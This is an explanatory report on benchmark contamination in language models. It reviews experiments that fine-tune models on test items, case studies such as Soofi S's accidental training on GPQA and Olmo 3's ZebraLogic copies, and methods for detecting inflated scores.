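
Some of the improvement probably came from the model learning to finish its responses within the token limit. The researchers cut responses off at 3,072 tokens, so a model that ran past the limit got no credit even if it would have reached the right answer. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the average response from a smaller model in the same family shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624.

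The gains were smaller on harder problems. When Zuo and colleagues trained this smaller model separately on each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, it gained 45 points on the easiest and 17 on the hardest. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), the same technique improved Qwen2.5-7B by 21.3 points on MATH-500 but by only 0.3 on SynLogic, a set of logic problems on which the model started at 1.5%. The model produced too few correct answers to learn from, even though it trained only on test questions.

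### Supervised fine-tuning on five tests

Most models gained much more on some tests than on others when they were trained on both the questions and the answers. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten chat models on test questions and answers from five benchmarks. They started with 14 models but dropped four that showed signs of having already seen one of the tests.

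They used two recipes, both of which showed the model each test item three times. For "mild" contamination, they mixed three copies of the test with 20,000 examples from a general instruction dataset and trained for one pass. For "intensive" contamination, they trained for three passes on the test alone. The table gives the resulting increases in percentage points, with the mild recipe first.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | RepliQA |
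|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3 / 8.2 | 5.1 / 6.5 | 26.0 / 32.6 | 12.5 / 22.0 | 10.1 / 16.9 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 8.1 / 40.4 | 7.0 / 7.1 | 23.4 / 35.3 | 15.4 / 20.6 | 27.0 / 54.3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 9.4 / 16.0 | 3.6 / 4.9 | 30.2 / 53.5 | 37.1 / 54.7 | 14.1 / 33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.6 / 14.4 | 14.1 / 18.8 | 23.8 / 36.8 | 8.3 / 18.7 | 53.8 / 78.7 |
| Falcon3 10B | 2.3 / 4.1 | 3.4 / 5.1 | 18.0 / 29.0 | 0.8 / 3.3 | 0.8 / 1.9 |
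| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.9 / 4.6 | 2.3 / 6.7 | 4.2 / 18.6 | 12.3 / 13.3 | 29.5 / 40.1 |
| Phi-3 medium (14B) | 3.9 / 6.1 | 8.4 / 10.6 | 8.8 / 15.8 | 2.1 / 4.9 | 7.2 / 13.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (16B) | 5.8 / 7.4 | 3.9 / 4.2 | 24.4 / 36.6 | 4.6 / 12.3 | 5.1 / 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.9 / 2.2 | 5.9 / 6.7 | 5.1 / 13.1 | 15.6 / 16.5 | 34.0 / 39.4 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 5.5 / 8.2 | 15.6 / 17.5 | 17.4 / 24.2 | 6.5 / 10.2 | 83.1 / 92.9 |
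| Average | 5.2 / 11.2 | 6.9 / 8.8 | 18.1 / 29.6 | 11.5 / 17.7 | 26.5 / 38.4 |

RepliQA is the clearest test of recall because its questions are about invented people and events, which a model cannot know about from elsewhere. Three exposures to the questions and answers raised Yi 1.5 34B's score by 92.9 points, which means it started at 7.1% at most and learned nearly the whole test. The same training recipe raised Falcon3 10B's score by only 1.9 points, so that model learned almost none of the test.

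The test items' effect was also only loosely related to their share of the data. They made up between 11% and 17% of the examples in the mild recipe and all of them in the intensive one, a six- to ninefold increase. The average gain roughly doubled on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, and rose by less than two thirds on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The doubling depends heavily on Yi 1.5 6B's jump of 40.4 points. Without that model, the average gain on ARC-Challenge would rise from 4.8 points with the mild recipe to 7.9 with the intensive one.

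An increase in the total score can also hide losses on individual questions. Vicuna gained 37.1 points on GSM8K with the mild recipe but then missed 22% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. The intensive recipe could damage a model's other abilities. After intensive training on RepliQA, Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) on general instruction text rose from 9.2 to 15.1. In most other cases, perplexity changed much less and often improved.

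Sun and colleagues measured what happens when test items make up a large part (the mild recipe) or a very large part (the intensive recipe) of the data used to fine-tune a finished model. They describe the mild recipe as a simulation of careless contamination during pretraining and the intensive one as a simulation of deliberate cheating. But even the mild mixture contained a far higher proportion of test items than any web crawl would. The recipes also don't imply intent, since a developer could dilute the test items on purpose or fine-tune on an undiluted test set by mistake.

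### A faded advantage returns

Test items seen in pretraining can affect the result even when the post-training data contain none. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* showed this with two versions of each of four pretrained models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion. Both versions trained on a further 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics, but for one version the first 2 billion tokens also contained five copies of the test items from GSM8K and MBPP. By the end of this training, that version had little or no measurable lead over the other.

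The researchers then gave both versions ordinary task training on the same practice questions from the benchmarks, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. Yet the version that had seen the test items scored more than 2 points higher in all but one of the reported comparisons, and as much as 4 points higher for the smallest model. The early exposure had apparently affected the model, but too weakly to change its answers until it practiced on similar questions.

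The difference for each model is close to what chance could produce. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and the paper's formula gives a 95% margin of about 3.5 to 3.8 points for the difference between two models that score between 50% and 70%. Treating the two scores as independent probably makes this margin too wide, since both models answered the same questions, but ignoring the variation between training runs makes it too narrow. The best evidence for the effect is that the exposed version scored higher for nearly every model and on both benchmarks.

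After supervised fine-tuning, the exposed models gained no extra lead on two related benchmarks, GSMPlus for mathematics and HumanEval for Python. After GRPO, they gained an extra lead on both, though a smaller one than on the planted tests. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into more general skill. The HumanEval result is stronger evidence for this, because GSMPlus consists of altered GSM8K questions, and a model might do better on it just by remembering the originals.

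Fine-tuning can also make a model forget test solutions it has memorised. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small models on different numbers of copies of the MATH test set, then fine-tuned them on MATH's practice problems. Models that had seen fewer than 10 copies became better at predicting the test solutions, those that had seen 10 didn't change, and those that had seen more became worse. Yet fine-tuning usually helped even the exposed models predict solutions to altered problems they had never seen. They were learning some mathematics while forgetting the memorised solutions, and in the heavily exposed models the forgetting had the larger effect on the original test.

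The two experiments differ in many ways, including how they measure success. One plausible reason for their opposite results is that further training can't make a faint memory much worse, and practice in the right format can improve it a lot, whereas a nearly perfect memory has little room to improve and is more likely to get worse.

One post-training step can also change how much a model gains from the next. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning on a few examples repeated many times produced higher scores at first than fine-tuning on more varied examples, but that the models trained on varied examples scored higher after reinforcement learning.

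### Rises that need no test items

Suppose two models each score 50 before post-training, and one of them was pretrained on web text that included the test questions. Their developers post-train them on the same data, which contain no test items. The unexposed model then scores 60 and the exposed one 63. Comparing them shows that 10 points of the exposed model's 13-point gain came from ordinary training and the other 3 from an exposure in pretraining that had not affected its earlier score. Outsiders rarely have an unexposed model for comparison, so they may see the 13-point rise during post-training and suspect that the developer fine-tuned on the test.

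Much larger rises can occur without any exposure to the test. Hou and colleagues used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train Qwen2.5-7B, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, rose from 9.2% to 45.7%. The questions have up to ten options, so the original model did no better than guessing. A version fine-tuned on another model's solutions to the mathematics problems scored only 1.1%. A score so far below guessing suggests that the scoring program often could not find a valid answer in the model's output. Much of the 36-point rise after reinforcement learning may therefore have come from the model giving answers in a form the program could read.

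A large rise in score from a pretrained model to its finished version is therefore weak evidence that the developer trained on the test. A small rise does not rule out such training, as Falcon3 10B's 1.9-point rise on RepliQA shows.

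## What do documented cases show about accident and intent?

In July 2026, a German research consortium had to explain why its new language model, Soofi S, had trained on reworded questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Outsiders had found the questions in training data that the consortium had disclosed. Because much of the record is public, the case shows in unusual detail how test questions can get into carefully chosen data without anyone intending it.

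### Practice questions from 25 benchmarks

Soofi S is a German and English model with 31.6 billion weights, of which it uses about 3.2 billion for each token. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) report in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that the model trained on about 27 trillion tokens between March and May 2026. The first 20 trillion came from a broad mixture of web pages, code and other text. The next phase, which they call annealing, used about 6.6 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, with training steps that shrank for most of the phase.

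The annealing data for Soofi S included QA-base, a small English and German dataset of reworded questions from the training splits of 25 standard benchmarks. The team added it on purpose, as ordinary task training, and Droste and colleagues compare it with similar material in the data for Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the questions were meant to teach the model the format of the tests.

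But GPQA has no training split. On Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, all its questions carry the default label "train". The consortium's program selected questions by that label, so along with the real practice questions from other benchmarks, it collected the GPQA test itself, including the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. The team's dataset then contained the test items, reworded in English and machine-translated into German.

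The developers had selected QA-base, so this was test-item training, and it happened during pretraining. Evidence besides the consortium's word suggests that it was a mistake. A full audit found the same problem with three more benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BLiMP (a test of grammar) and Inverse Scaling (a set of tasks on which larger models had tended to do worse). The consortium had not reported Soofi S's results on any of them. A team trying to inflate its results would have had little reason to train on tests it did not report, whereas a program that relied on labels would have included them along with GPQA. The team had also listed QA-base by name in its account of the training data, which would have been odd if it had included the test questions deliberately.

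### A score that rose without a jump

As Soofi S trained, its score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, or from 64 correct answers to 86, with no jump when the test items entered the data. Its score on HumanEval, which the audit did not list as affected, rose by 18.3 points, so someone looking only at the scores would have had more reason to suspect HumanEval.

The report's data tables show that the model saw the questions repeatedly, despite the lack of a jump. The annealing phase repeated QA-base ten times in each language, so if the dataset contained one rewording of each question per language, the model saw each GPQA question about 20 times.

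Droste and colleagues mixed all the data evenly within each phase, so the ten passes were scattered over trillions of tokens of other text. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the annealing data, and GPQA was one of its 25 benchmarks. If the model was learning the answers, it was probably learning them a little at a time, which would make its score rise gradually.

The test items entered the training data at the start of annealing, when the team also replaced its broad mixture with better web pages and more code, reasoning and German, and began to reduce the size of the training steps. The model's error in predicting text dropped sharply. Many scores would be expected to rise at that point even without the test items, and the team had no second model trained on the same data without GPQA for comparison. The scores also vary by chance, since a score of about 40% on 198 questions has a typical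 error of three to four percentage points.

Nobody has measured how much of the 11-point rise came from exposure. The large amount of other text in the training data is a reason to expect a small effect. Soofi S trained on about 840 tokens per weight, some 42 times what the Chinchilla rule recommends. Bordt and colleagues found that a dozen copies of a test question had no detectable effect on a small model trained on 15 times the recommended amount. Michael Fromm, one of the project's technical leads, told The Decoder that the rule does not apply to models like Soofi S, which use only some of their weights at a time, so the comparison is rough.

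The timing is a reason to expect a larger effect. Annealing took up almost exactly the last quarter of the run, and the Hubble models memorized planted items best when the copies appeared only in the last quarter. Droste and colleagues took their reported scores at the end of annealing, before a short final phase on long documents, so no later training could have weakened any memorization of the questions by Soofi S.

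### Withdrawn scores and new averages

Before the discovery, the consortium had treated GPQA as one of the model's successes. Soofi S has the same architecture as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, and Droste and colleagues compared the two models to measure the effect of their own choice of data. They called the model's graduate-level science performance "particularly strong" and attributed it mainly to the annealing phase. Some of the original comparisons, in percent correct, were as follows.

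| Benchmark | Soofi S | Nemotron 3 Nano | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.4 | 33.8 | +9.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond in German | 41.9 | 37.4 | +4.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.6 | 89.4 | +1.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology subjects | 75.9 | 74.8 | +1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 51.4 | 51.6 | −0.2 |
| Minerva-500 (mathematics) | 79.4 | 64.0 | +15.4 |
| German language proficiency | 88.8 | 73.7 | +15.1 |

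Soofi S's 9.6-point lead on GPQA-Diamond could have prompted someone to check the data, but it could not have shown what they would find. In hindsight, the lead looks odd beside the tiny differences on the other science and knowledge tests, but Soofi S had even larger leads in mathematics and German, where the audit reported no such problem. Chance alone might also produce a lead of about 9.6 points between two equally good models on a test of 198 questions.

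The consortium's revised report documents the error and drops GPQA from the evaluation, along with a group of benchmarks that the first version had labelled "held-out". The team recalculated the averages for all 16 models in the comparison. Soofi S's English average rose from 70.1 to 77.3 and its German average from 79.1 to 85.3. These averages rose only because the revision removed tests on which the model had scored low, so they cannot be compared with the old ones. According to The Decoder, the consortium says the order of the models stayed the same.

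The consortium also stopped relying on labels and now automatically compares its training data with all the test questions. The timing of this check matters because wording filters miss most reworded questions, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with Olmo 3. A check of the finished QA-base might therefore have missed the GPQA items, whereas a check of the original questions, before anyone reworded them, would have found exact matches.

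Nicolas Flores-Herr of the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, who took part in the project, argues that the incident shows the open approach working, because the community could find the problem only by seeing the data. The team adds that the affected data are a tiny fraction of the whole and that about 152,000 individual results are available for checking. It also cites an evaluation by Ellamind, a company in the consortium, that confirmed the results with test questions Soofi S could not have seen.

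Flores-Herr's argument is convincing about the discovery. The small fraction is less reassuring, since ten repetitions of a short test can matter even when they are a tiny part of the data. Ellamind's check is better evidence that the model is good in general, but it is not independent, because two of the people who developed the original evaluation work there. The check also doesn't show what Soofi S would have scored on GPQA without the exposure.

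### Exact copies in Olmo 3's last stage

The Allen Institute made a similar mistake with Olmo 3, this time in post-training. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in the reinforcement-learning data. That data contained about 169,000 prompts, so one copy of each of those puzzles would make up about 0.3% of it. The larger puzzles were the most affected, with at least 70% copied for grids of four by four and above.

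Olmo 3's published scores on ZebraLogic were 18% after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4% after preference training and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies of the puzzles in the preference data, so they attribute the first rise to better general reasoning. They think the second rise was probably due to training on the test.

That is plausible, but the scores do little to support it. The score rose by 10.4 points in the stage without copies and by 4.5 points in the stage with them, and reinforcement learning on other problems could also have produced a 4.5-point gain. The copies were also most common among the large puzzles. The model solves less than a third of the benchmark, so it may have failed nearly every attempt at those puzzles, which would have left reinforcement learning little to strengthen. Anyone who tried to locate the test items by the largest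 score increase would have picked the wrong stage.

The Olmo team has since corrected the data. Spiesberger and colleagues call the contamination they study "likely accidental rather than adversarial", though they do not trace how the puzzles got into the dataset. The source of the contamination is better documented in the Soofi S case, where the audit identified the faulty step.

In both cases, people selected data carefully and still trained on a test they planned to report. Spiesberger and colleagues warn that it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since the finding was possible only because the model is open. They fear that drawing this conclusion would give developers a reason to be less open. A developer that keeps its data secret could have made the same mistake many times without its customers, or perhaps even its own staff, knowing.

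### The Llama 4 version on LMArena

Meta's purpose in the Llama 4 case is partly on record and partly disputed. When Meta released the model family in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. LMArena ranks models by the votes of visitors, who enter a prompt and choose the answer they prefer from two unnamed models.

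The version that Meta entered on LMArena was not the one that people could download. Meta disclosed this only by calling it an "experimental chat version" and by noting under a chart that the tested model was "optimized for conversationality". LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what LMArena expected. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said that the answers' style and tone had been an important factor. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd. Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants.

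Meta said that it tuned that version for conversation. LMArena has no fixed questions or answer key, so tuning a model to give answers that voters like is task training, not training on test items. The fair complaint is that readers could easily take a result for one model as evidence about another.

Selection can also raise a benchmark score without any training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of LMArena, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before a model release. If a company tests many versions and publishes only the best result, that result tends to be partly luck.

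In the same week, a more serious accusation appeared in an anonymous post on a Chinese-language forum. The post, supposedly by a Meta employee who had resigned, alleged that managers had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into the post-training data. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, called this "simply not true" and said "we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users were seeing to early technical problems in the services that ran the model.

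In January 2026 the Financial Times published an interview with Yann LeCun, who was leaving Meta after many years as its chief AI scientist. LeCun said that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. This is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, although many readers took it as a confession to everything Meta had been accused of. A company can pick the version of its model that scores best on each test without training any version on the test questions. LeCun also did not lead the team that built Llama 4, so he may not have known every detail of its training data.

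Meta published Llama 4's weights but not its training data, so the public has no record against which to check the anonymous allegation of test training or the named executive's denial. The model's fall from second place to 32nd on a leaderboard doesn't help settle the question, because that leaderboard has no test set to train on.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath began with access to the test, not with a suspicious dataset. The research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024, when the best models solved less than 2% of them. In December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%.

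Epoch did not publicly acknowledge OpenAI's support for the benchmark until around the time of o3's launch. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about this support. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to most of the solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, called the lack of openness a mistake and said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier.

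Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. He added that OpenAI's staff had publicly described FrontierMath as "strongly held out", which matched Epoch's understanding. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that o3's score was legitimate but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own evaluation. To make such checks possible, Epoch was preparing a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

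The released version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This result is hard to compare with OpenAI's from December, although critics saw it as confirming their suspicions. OpenAI had probably allowed much more computation and had used an earlier set of problems, and the model it released was not the one it had tested. Training on the problems would not explain the drop particularly well either, since a model that had memorised answers should still reproduce many of them when someone else tests it.

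A better test compares a model's results on problems OpenAI had with its results on problems OpenAI did not have. Epoch could do this with the benchmark's hardest tier, where OpenAI had access to 28 problems and their solutions and Epoch held out another 20. In January 2026 Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%). If access to the solutions had helped the model a great deal, we would expect it to have done better on the 28. The samples are small, and the held-out problems may have been easier, so these results don't rule out a modest benefit.

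This is reassuring about GPT-5.2 Pro, but it cannot show what OpenAI did with o3 more than a year earlier. Even a perfect comparison would measure only whether access had raised the score, not whether OpenAI had kept its promise. Checking that would require OpenAI's unpublished records of what went into the training data. Soofi S's score on GPQA had looked much less surprising than o3's on FrontierMath, yet within two weeks of Soofi S's release the public knew which test questions it had trained on and which label had allowed them into its training data.

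## What do changed and newly written questions reveal?

Epoch could compare problems OpenAI had received with problems it had not. For a public benchmark, anyone can make a similar comparison without seeing the model's training data, by changing the benchmark's questions or writing new ones. If the new questions are as hard as the old ones and the model does worse on them, something about the old ones helped it.

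The table shows how a model with a high benchmark score should perform on four other kinds of question, depending on how it achieved that score. The data cutoff is the date of the latest material in the model's training data.

| Reason for the high score | Reworded test item | New item of the same kind | Related benchmark | Item written after the data cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds, unless it requires recent facts |
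| Practice on similar examples | Holds | Mostly holds | May fall | Mostly holds, if the item is of the same kind |
| Memory of a test item's solution | Mostly holds | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Memory of a test item's wording | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |

A model cannot have seen questions in training that were written after its training cutoff. If its score falls on new questions, it should fall only to what the model would have scored without having seen the original test. For example, a model that has memorised a whole test but could have solved 95% of it unaided should lose about 5 points on new questions.

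A model trained on a benchmark's questions is expected to score lower on new ones whether the original questions got into its training data by accident or on purpose, so a drop on new questions is not evidence that the training was deliberate.

Training on test items can also improve a model's performance on similar items it has not seen. Olmo 3, for example, was trained on half of MuSR and did about as well on the other half, so new murder mysteries would not have revealed that training.

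### ConStat's three comparisons

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) turned such comparisons into a statistical test. It departs from the usual meaning of contamination by defining it as inflated performance that does not carry over to other questions, whatever the cause. Under this definition, a model that trained on a benchmark without benefiting is not contaminated. A model that had never seen the benchmark could still count as contaminated if task training had raised its score on that benchmark alone.

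ConStat classifies contamination by how far a model's performance carries over to other questions. In syntax-specific contamination, the model fails on reworded questions. In sample-specific contamination, it handles reworded questions but does worse on new questions of the same kind. In benchmark-specific contamination, it handles both but does worse on a related benchmark. ConStat treats this last type as by far the least serious, since even small differences between two benchmarks can affect a score.

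A model may score lower on a comparison test simply because that test is harder. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore also gave both tests to 20 reference models from well-known developers, and added an imaginary model that guesses at random. They then calculated

δ = S(M) − H(S_ref(M))

S(M) is the model's score on the original test, and S_ref(M) is its score on the comparison test. H converts S_ref(M) into the score we would expect on the original. For example, if the model ranks above 70% of the reference models on the comparison test, H gives the score that would put it above 70% of them on the original. The estimated inflation, δ, is the difference between S(M) and this expected score.

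In their illustration, a model gets 60% on the comparison test and 72% on the original, a raw gap of 12 points. But the comparison test is easier, and reference models that get 60% on it would be expected to get only 37% on the original. The estimated inflation is therefore 35 points. To see whether chance could explain such a result, the researchers repeat the calculation many times with random selections of the reference models and questions.

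Researchers tried the method on 61 models that they had deliberately fine-tuned on test questions, either in the original wording or reworded. New questions detected 98% of these models. Rewordings detected 89% of the 46 trained on the original wording. On GSM8K, rewordings did not detect the models trained on reworded questions, as expected, or those trained on the questions only once. Rewording a test therefore seems to detect mainly heavy memorisation, and writing new questions is the more sensitive check.

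None of the 20 reference models did significantly worse than expected on reworded questions. With new questions, the method found that Mistral 7B's GSM8K score was inflated by about 8 points and Llama 3 70B's score on ARC-Challenge, the school science test, by almost 7.

The largest gap came from a comparison with a related benchmark, and it probably has little to do with memorisation. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than its result on MathQA, another mathematics test, would predict. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, whereas the researchers' version of MathQA required it to choose an answer immediately. The researchers suspect this difference explains the gap, because Phi-2 is a small model whose training concentrated on reasoning.

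The method also depends on the reference models. If their scores are inflated too, H includes the usual amount of inflation and δ measures only inflation beyond that. Dekoninck and colleagues dropped Mistral 7B from the reference set for this reason, but kept two Llama models that they thought were very likely contaminated. They argue that relative scores are enough for choosing between models. This is true, but predicting how many new questions a model will answer correctly also requires knowing the shared inflation.

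### Pelicans, otters and whales

Willison predicted that new items of the same kind, with other creatures on other vehicles, would expose a lab that trained for his pelican. He had only spot-checked this himself, and he praised Castillo for testing it much more diligently in July 2026 (Willison, 2026).

Castillo combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). Seven models from seven labs each drew all 48 combinations three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action in each drawing from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

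The famous prompt, a pelican on a bicycle, ranked 42nd among the 48 combinations. Pelicans ranked sixth among the eight animals, and bicycles fifth among the six vehicles. But pelicans and bicycles may be hard to draw. The judge found a missing or disconnected part in two thirds of the bicycle pictures, so a lab could have trained its model on bicycles and the model could still have drawn skateboards better.

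To allow for difficulty, Castillo fitted a regression, which in words is

score = lab + combination + lab's pelican effect + lab's bicycle effect + lab's pelican-on-bicycle effect + error

The first term is how well the lab's model draws in general, and the second is how easy each of the 48 combinations is for the models as a group. The pelican effect measures how much better or worse the lab does on drawings of pelicans than the average lab, given its general level. The bicycle effect does the same for bicycles. The pelican-on-bicycle effect is any further difference on the famous combination, beyond what the other effects account for. Seven labs with three effects each make 21 estimates.

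If a lab had trained on the famous prompt, at least one of its effects should be clearly positive. The pelican effects ranged from −0.11 to +0.14 points, and none was close to significant. The largest bicycle effect was +0.27, for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, with a p-value of 0.022. If there were no real effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur about 2% of the time. The largest effect for the combination of the two was +0.35, for GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a p-value of 0.12.

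Neither is good evidence of training. With 21 estimates and the usual significance threshold of 0.05, we would expect about one false positive, and Gemini's was the only estimate that passed. A standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.002.

However, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Castillo puts the 95% intervals at about ±0.6 points on average. Gemini's p-value implies that the interval for its bicycle effect is only about ±0.23, so the wider intervals must be mainly those for pelicans on bicycles, where each lab's estimate depends heavily on three drawings. If training had improved a lab's drawings of pelicans on bicycles by 0.6 points, the test would have had only about an even chance of detecting it.

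The regression would miss a boost that all the labs shared, however large. If every lab had trained on the prompt and gained a full point, the regression would treat the combination as one point easier and estimate an effect of zero for each lab. ConStat has the same problem when its reference models are contaminated. Castillo's conclusion that no lab draws the combination better than its pelicans and bicycles predict is too strong, because the regression tests only whether a lab stands out from the others. The combination's low rank does not rule out a shared boost either, because the combination might have ranked 48th without training.

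One could look for a shared boost by giving the same 48 prompts to models from before October 2024, when Willison started using the pelican prompt. If the pelican on a bicycle had since risen in the ranking by much more than similar combinations, that would be suspicious. But the older models drew so badly that their ranking might be mostly noise.

Castillo also looked for signs of a memorised picture, but the evidence is weak. The pelican on a bicycle was the only combination to face right in all 21 drawings, though two others did so in 20 of 21, and 81% of all bicycle drawings and 78% of all pelican drawings faced right.

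The regression also could not detect training on SVG drawing in general, which would raise a lab's scores for all 48 combinations. Castillo reports that Google openly trains its models this way. The denial by OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin concerned SVG art as a whole, so if accurate, it rules out such general training at OpenAI, which Castillo's experiment could not do. But Willison quoted the denial in November 2025, so it is not evidence about how OpenAI trained later models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, which Castillo tested, and GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the experiment.

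Willison had another reason for doubting that exposure would help. He wrote that a model trained on his published collection would draw some very weird pelicans. This argument became less persuasive once he began publishing good drawings.

### Making the memorised answer wrong

A model that remembers a test item's solution can still use it when someone rewords the question. An evaluator can prevent this by changing the question so that the right answer changes too.

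In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) altered the images used to test vision-language models, which can answer questions about images. For a question that asks for the speed limit on a road, they used an image generator to change the number on the sign while keeping the rest of the scene much the same. They then deliberately trained two models on MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images, and compared results on the original and altered versions.

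| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, not trained on the test | 37.8 | 69.3 | +31.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, two passes over the test | 48.9 | 37.4 | −11.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, not trained on the test | 62.0 | 78.2 | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, two passes over the test | 98.0 | 55.0 | −43.0 |

The method flags a model if it scores lower on the altered questions than on the originals, and it flagged every model that had trained on the test, even after a single pass. But the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much the training inflated the original score. Qwen's score dropped by 43 points, although training on the test had raised its score on the original questions by only 36. The training had also lowered its score on the altered questions by 23 points, presumably because Qwen often gave the memorised answer to a picture that only looked familiar.

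The untrained models' results show that the altered questions were also much easier. A lightly exposed model might gain more from the easier questions than it lost by misapplying what it had memorized, and its score would then rise. The experiment did not test exposure as light as a few copies in a web crawl.

The same approach works for programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated a comparison of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents, with their versions in another benchmark, MaxxBench. The makers of MaxxBench had changed the requirements or starting code and updated the tests to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones. Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%, respectively.

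The models are recent and the drops are large, but the cause is uncertain. The paper suggests that the models may have overfitted to the familiar tasks, and it associates such drops with optimising for a benchmark without using its test items. Memory of the original tasks would also produce a drop. The changed tasks may also be harder, because a new rule, such as a requirement for lowercase filenames, is one more thing to get wrong. The two models lost similar amounts, 13.3 and 15.8 points, as we would expect if difficulty were the main cause. Results from models released before DeepSWE would help to settle this, because those models could not have trained on its tasks.

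### A thousand new arithmetic problems

The best-known attempt to write a matching new test is GSM1k, introduced in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write its 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models, and initially kept them private.

The new problems were written with unusual care to match the difficulty of the GSM8K problems, with about as many steps and answers of similar size. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. That group had only 14 people, so the test could have missed a modest difference. But GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which are too old to have trained on GSM8K, also did about equally well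 on both sets.

The largest drop in score on the new problems was about 8 points. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, whereas the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets. Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the leading models may also have seen GSM8K, but could solve such problems anyway. They suspect this because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, the absence of a drop is good evidence that a score is not inflated, but the model may still have seen the test.

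The drops also did not always come with other signs of exposure. Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral 7B trained with synthetic mathematics data, had one of the largest drops, although it did not assign especially high probability to the text of the GSM8K questions. The Llemma models had hardly any drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. The researchers conclude that memorised test items explain only part of the pattern. They suggest that developers may also have collected data similar to the benchmark, or chosen which version of a model to release by its benchmark score.

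### This year's competition

Mathematics competitions supply new problems every year, and the organisers check that they are original. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on new competitions within hours or days of the event. They also compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition, and HMMT, a less famous one run by students at Harvard and MIT.

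The researchers used human results to correct for differences in difficulty between years. If contestants at a given percentile scored 50% in 2025 and 55% in 2024, then a model that scored 50% in 2025 should score about 55% in 2024. Many models beat this expectation on AIME 2024, often by 10 to 20 points, and QwQ-Preview-32B beat it by about 40. The gaps on HMMT were much smaller. The researchers attribute the AIME gaps to contamination, and suggest that HMMT problems are less likely to be in training data because the competition is less prominent.

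The contrast with HMMT makes their explanation more convincing, but human results are an imperfect correction for difficulty, since people and models don't always find the same problems hard. On average, the models in the study got 69% of the number theory problems right and 49% of the combinatorics problems, so a competition with more combinatorics could lower the models' scores without affecting the contestants'.

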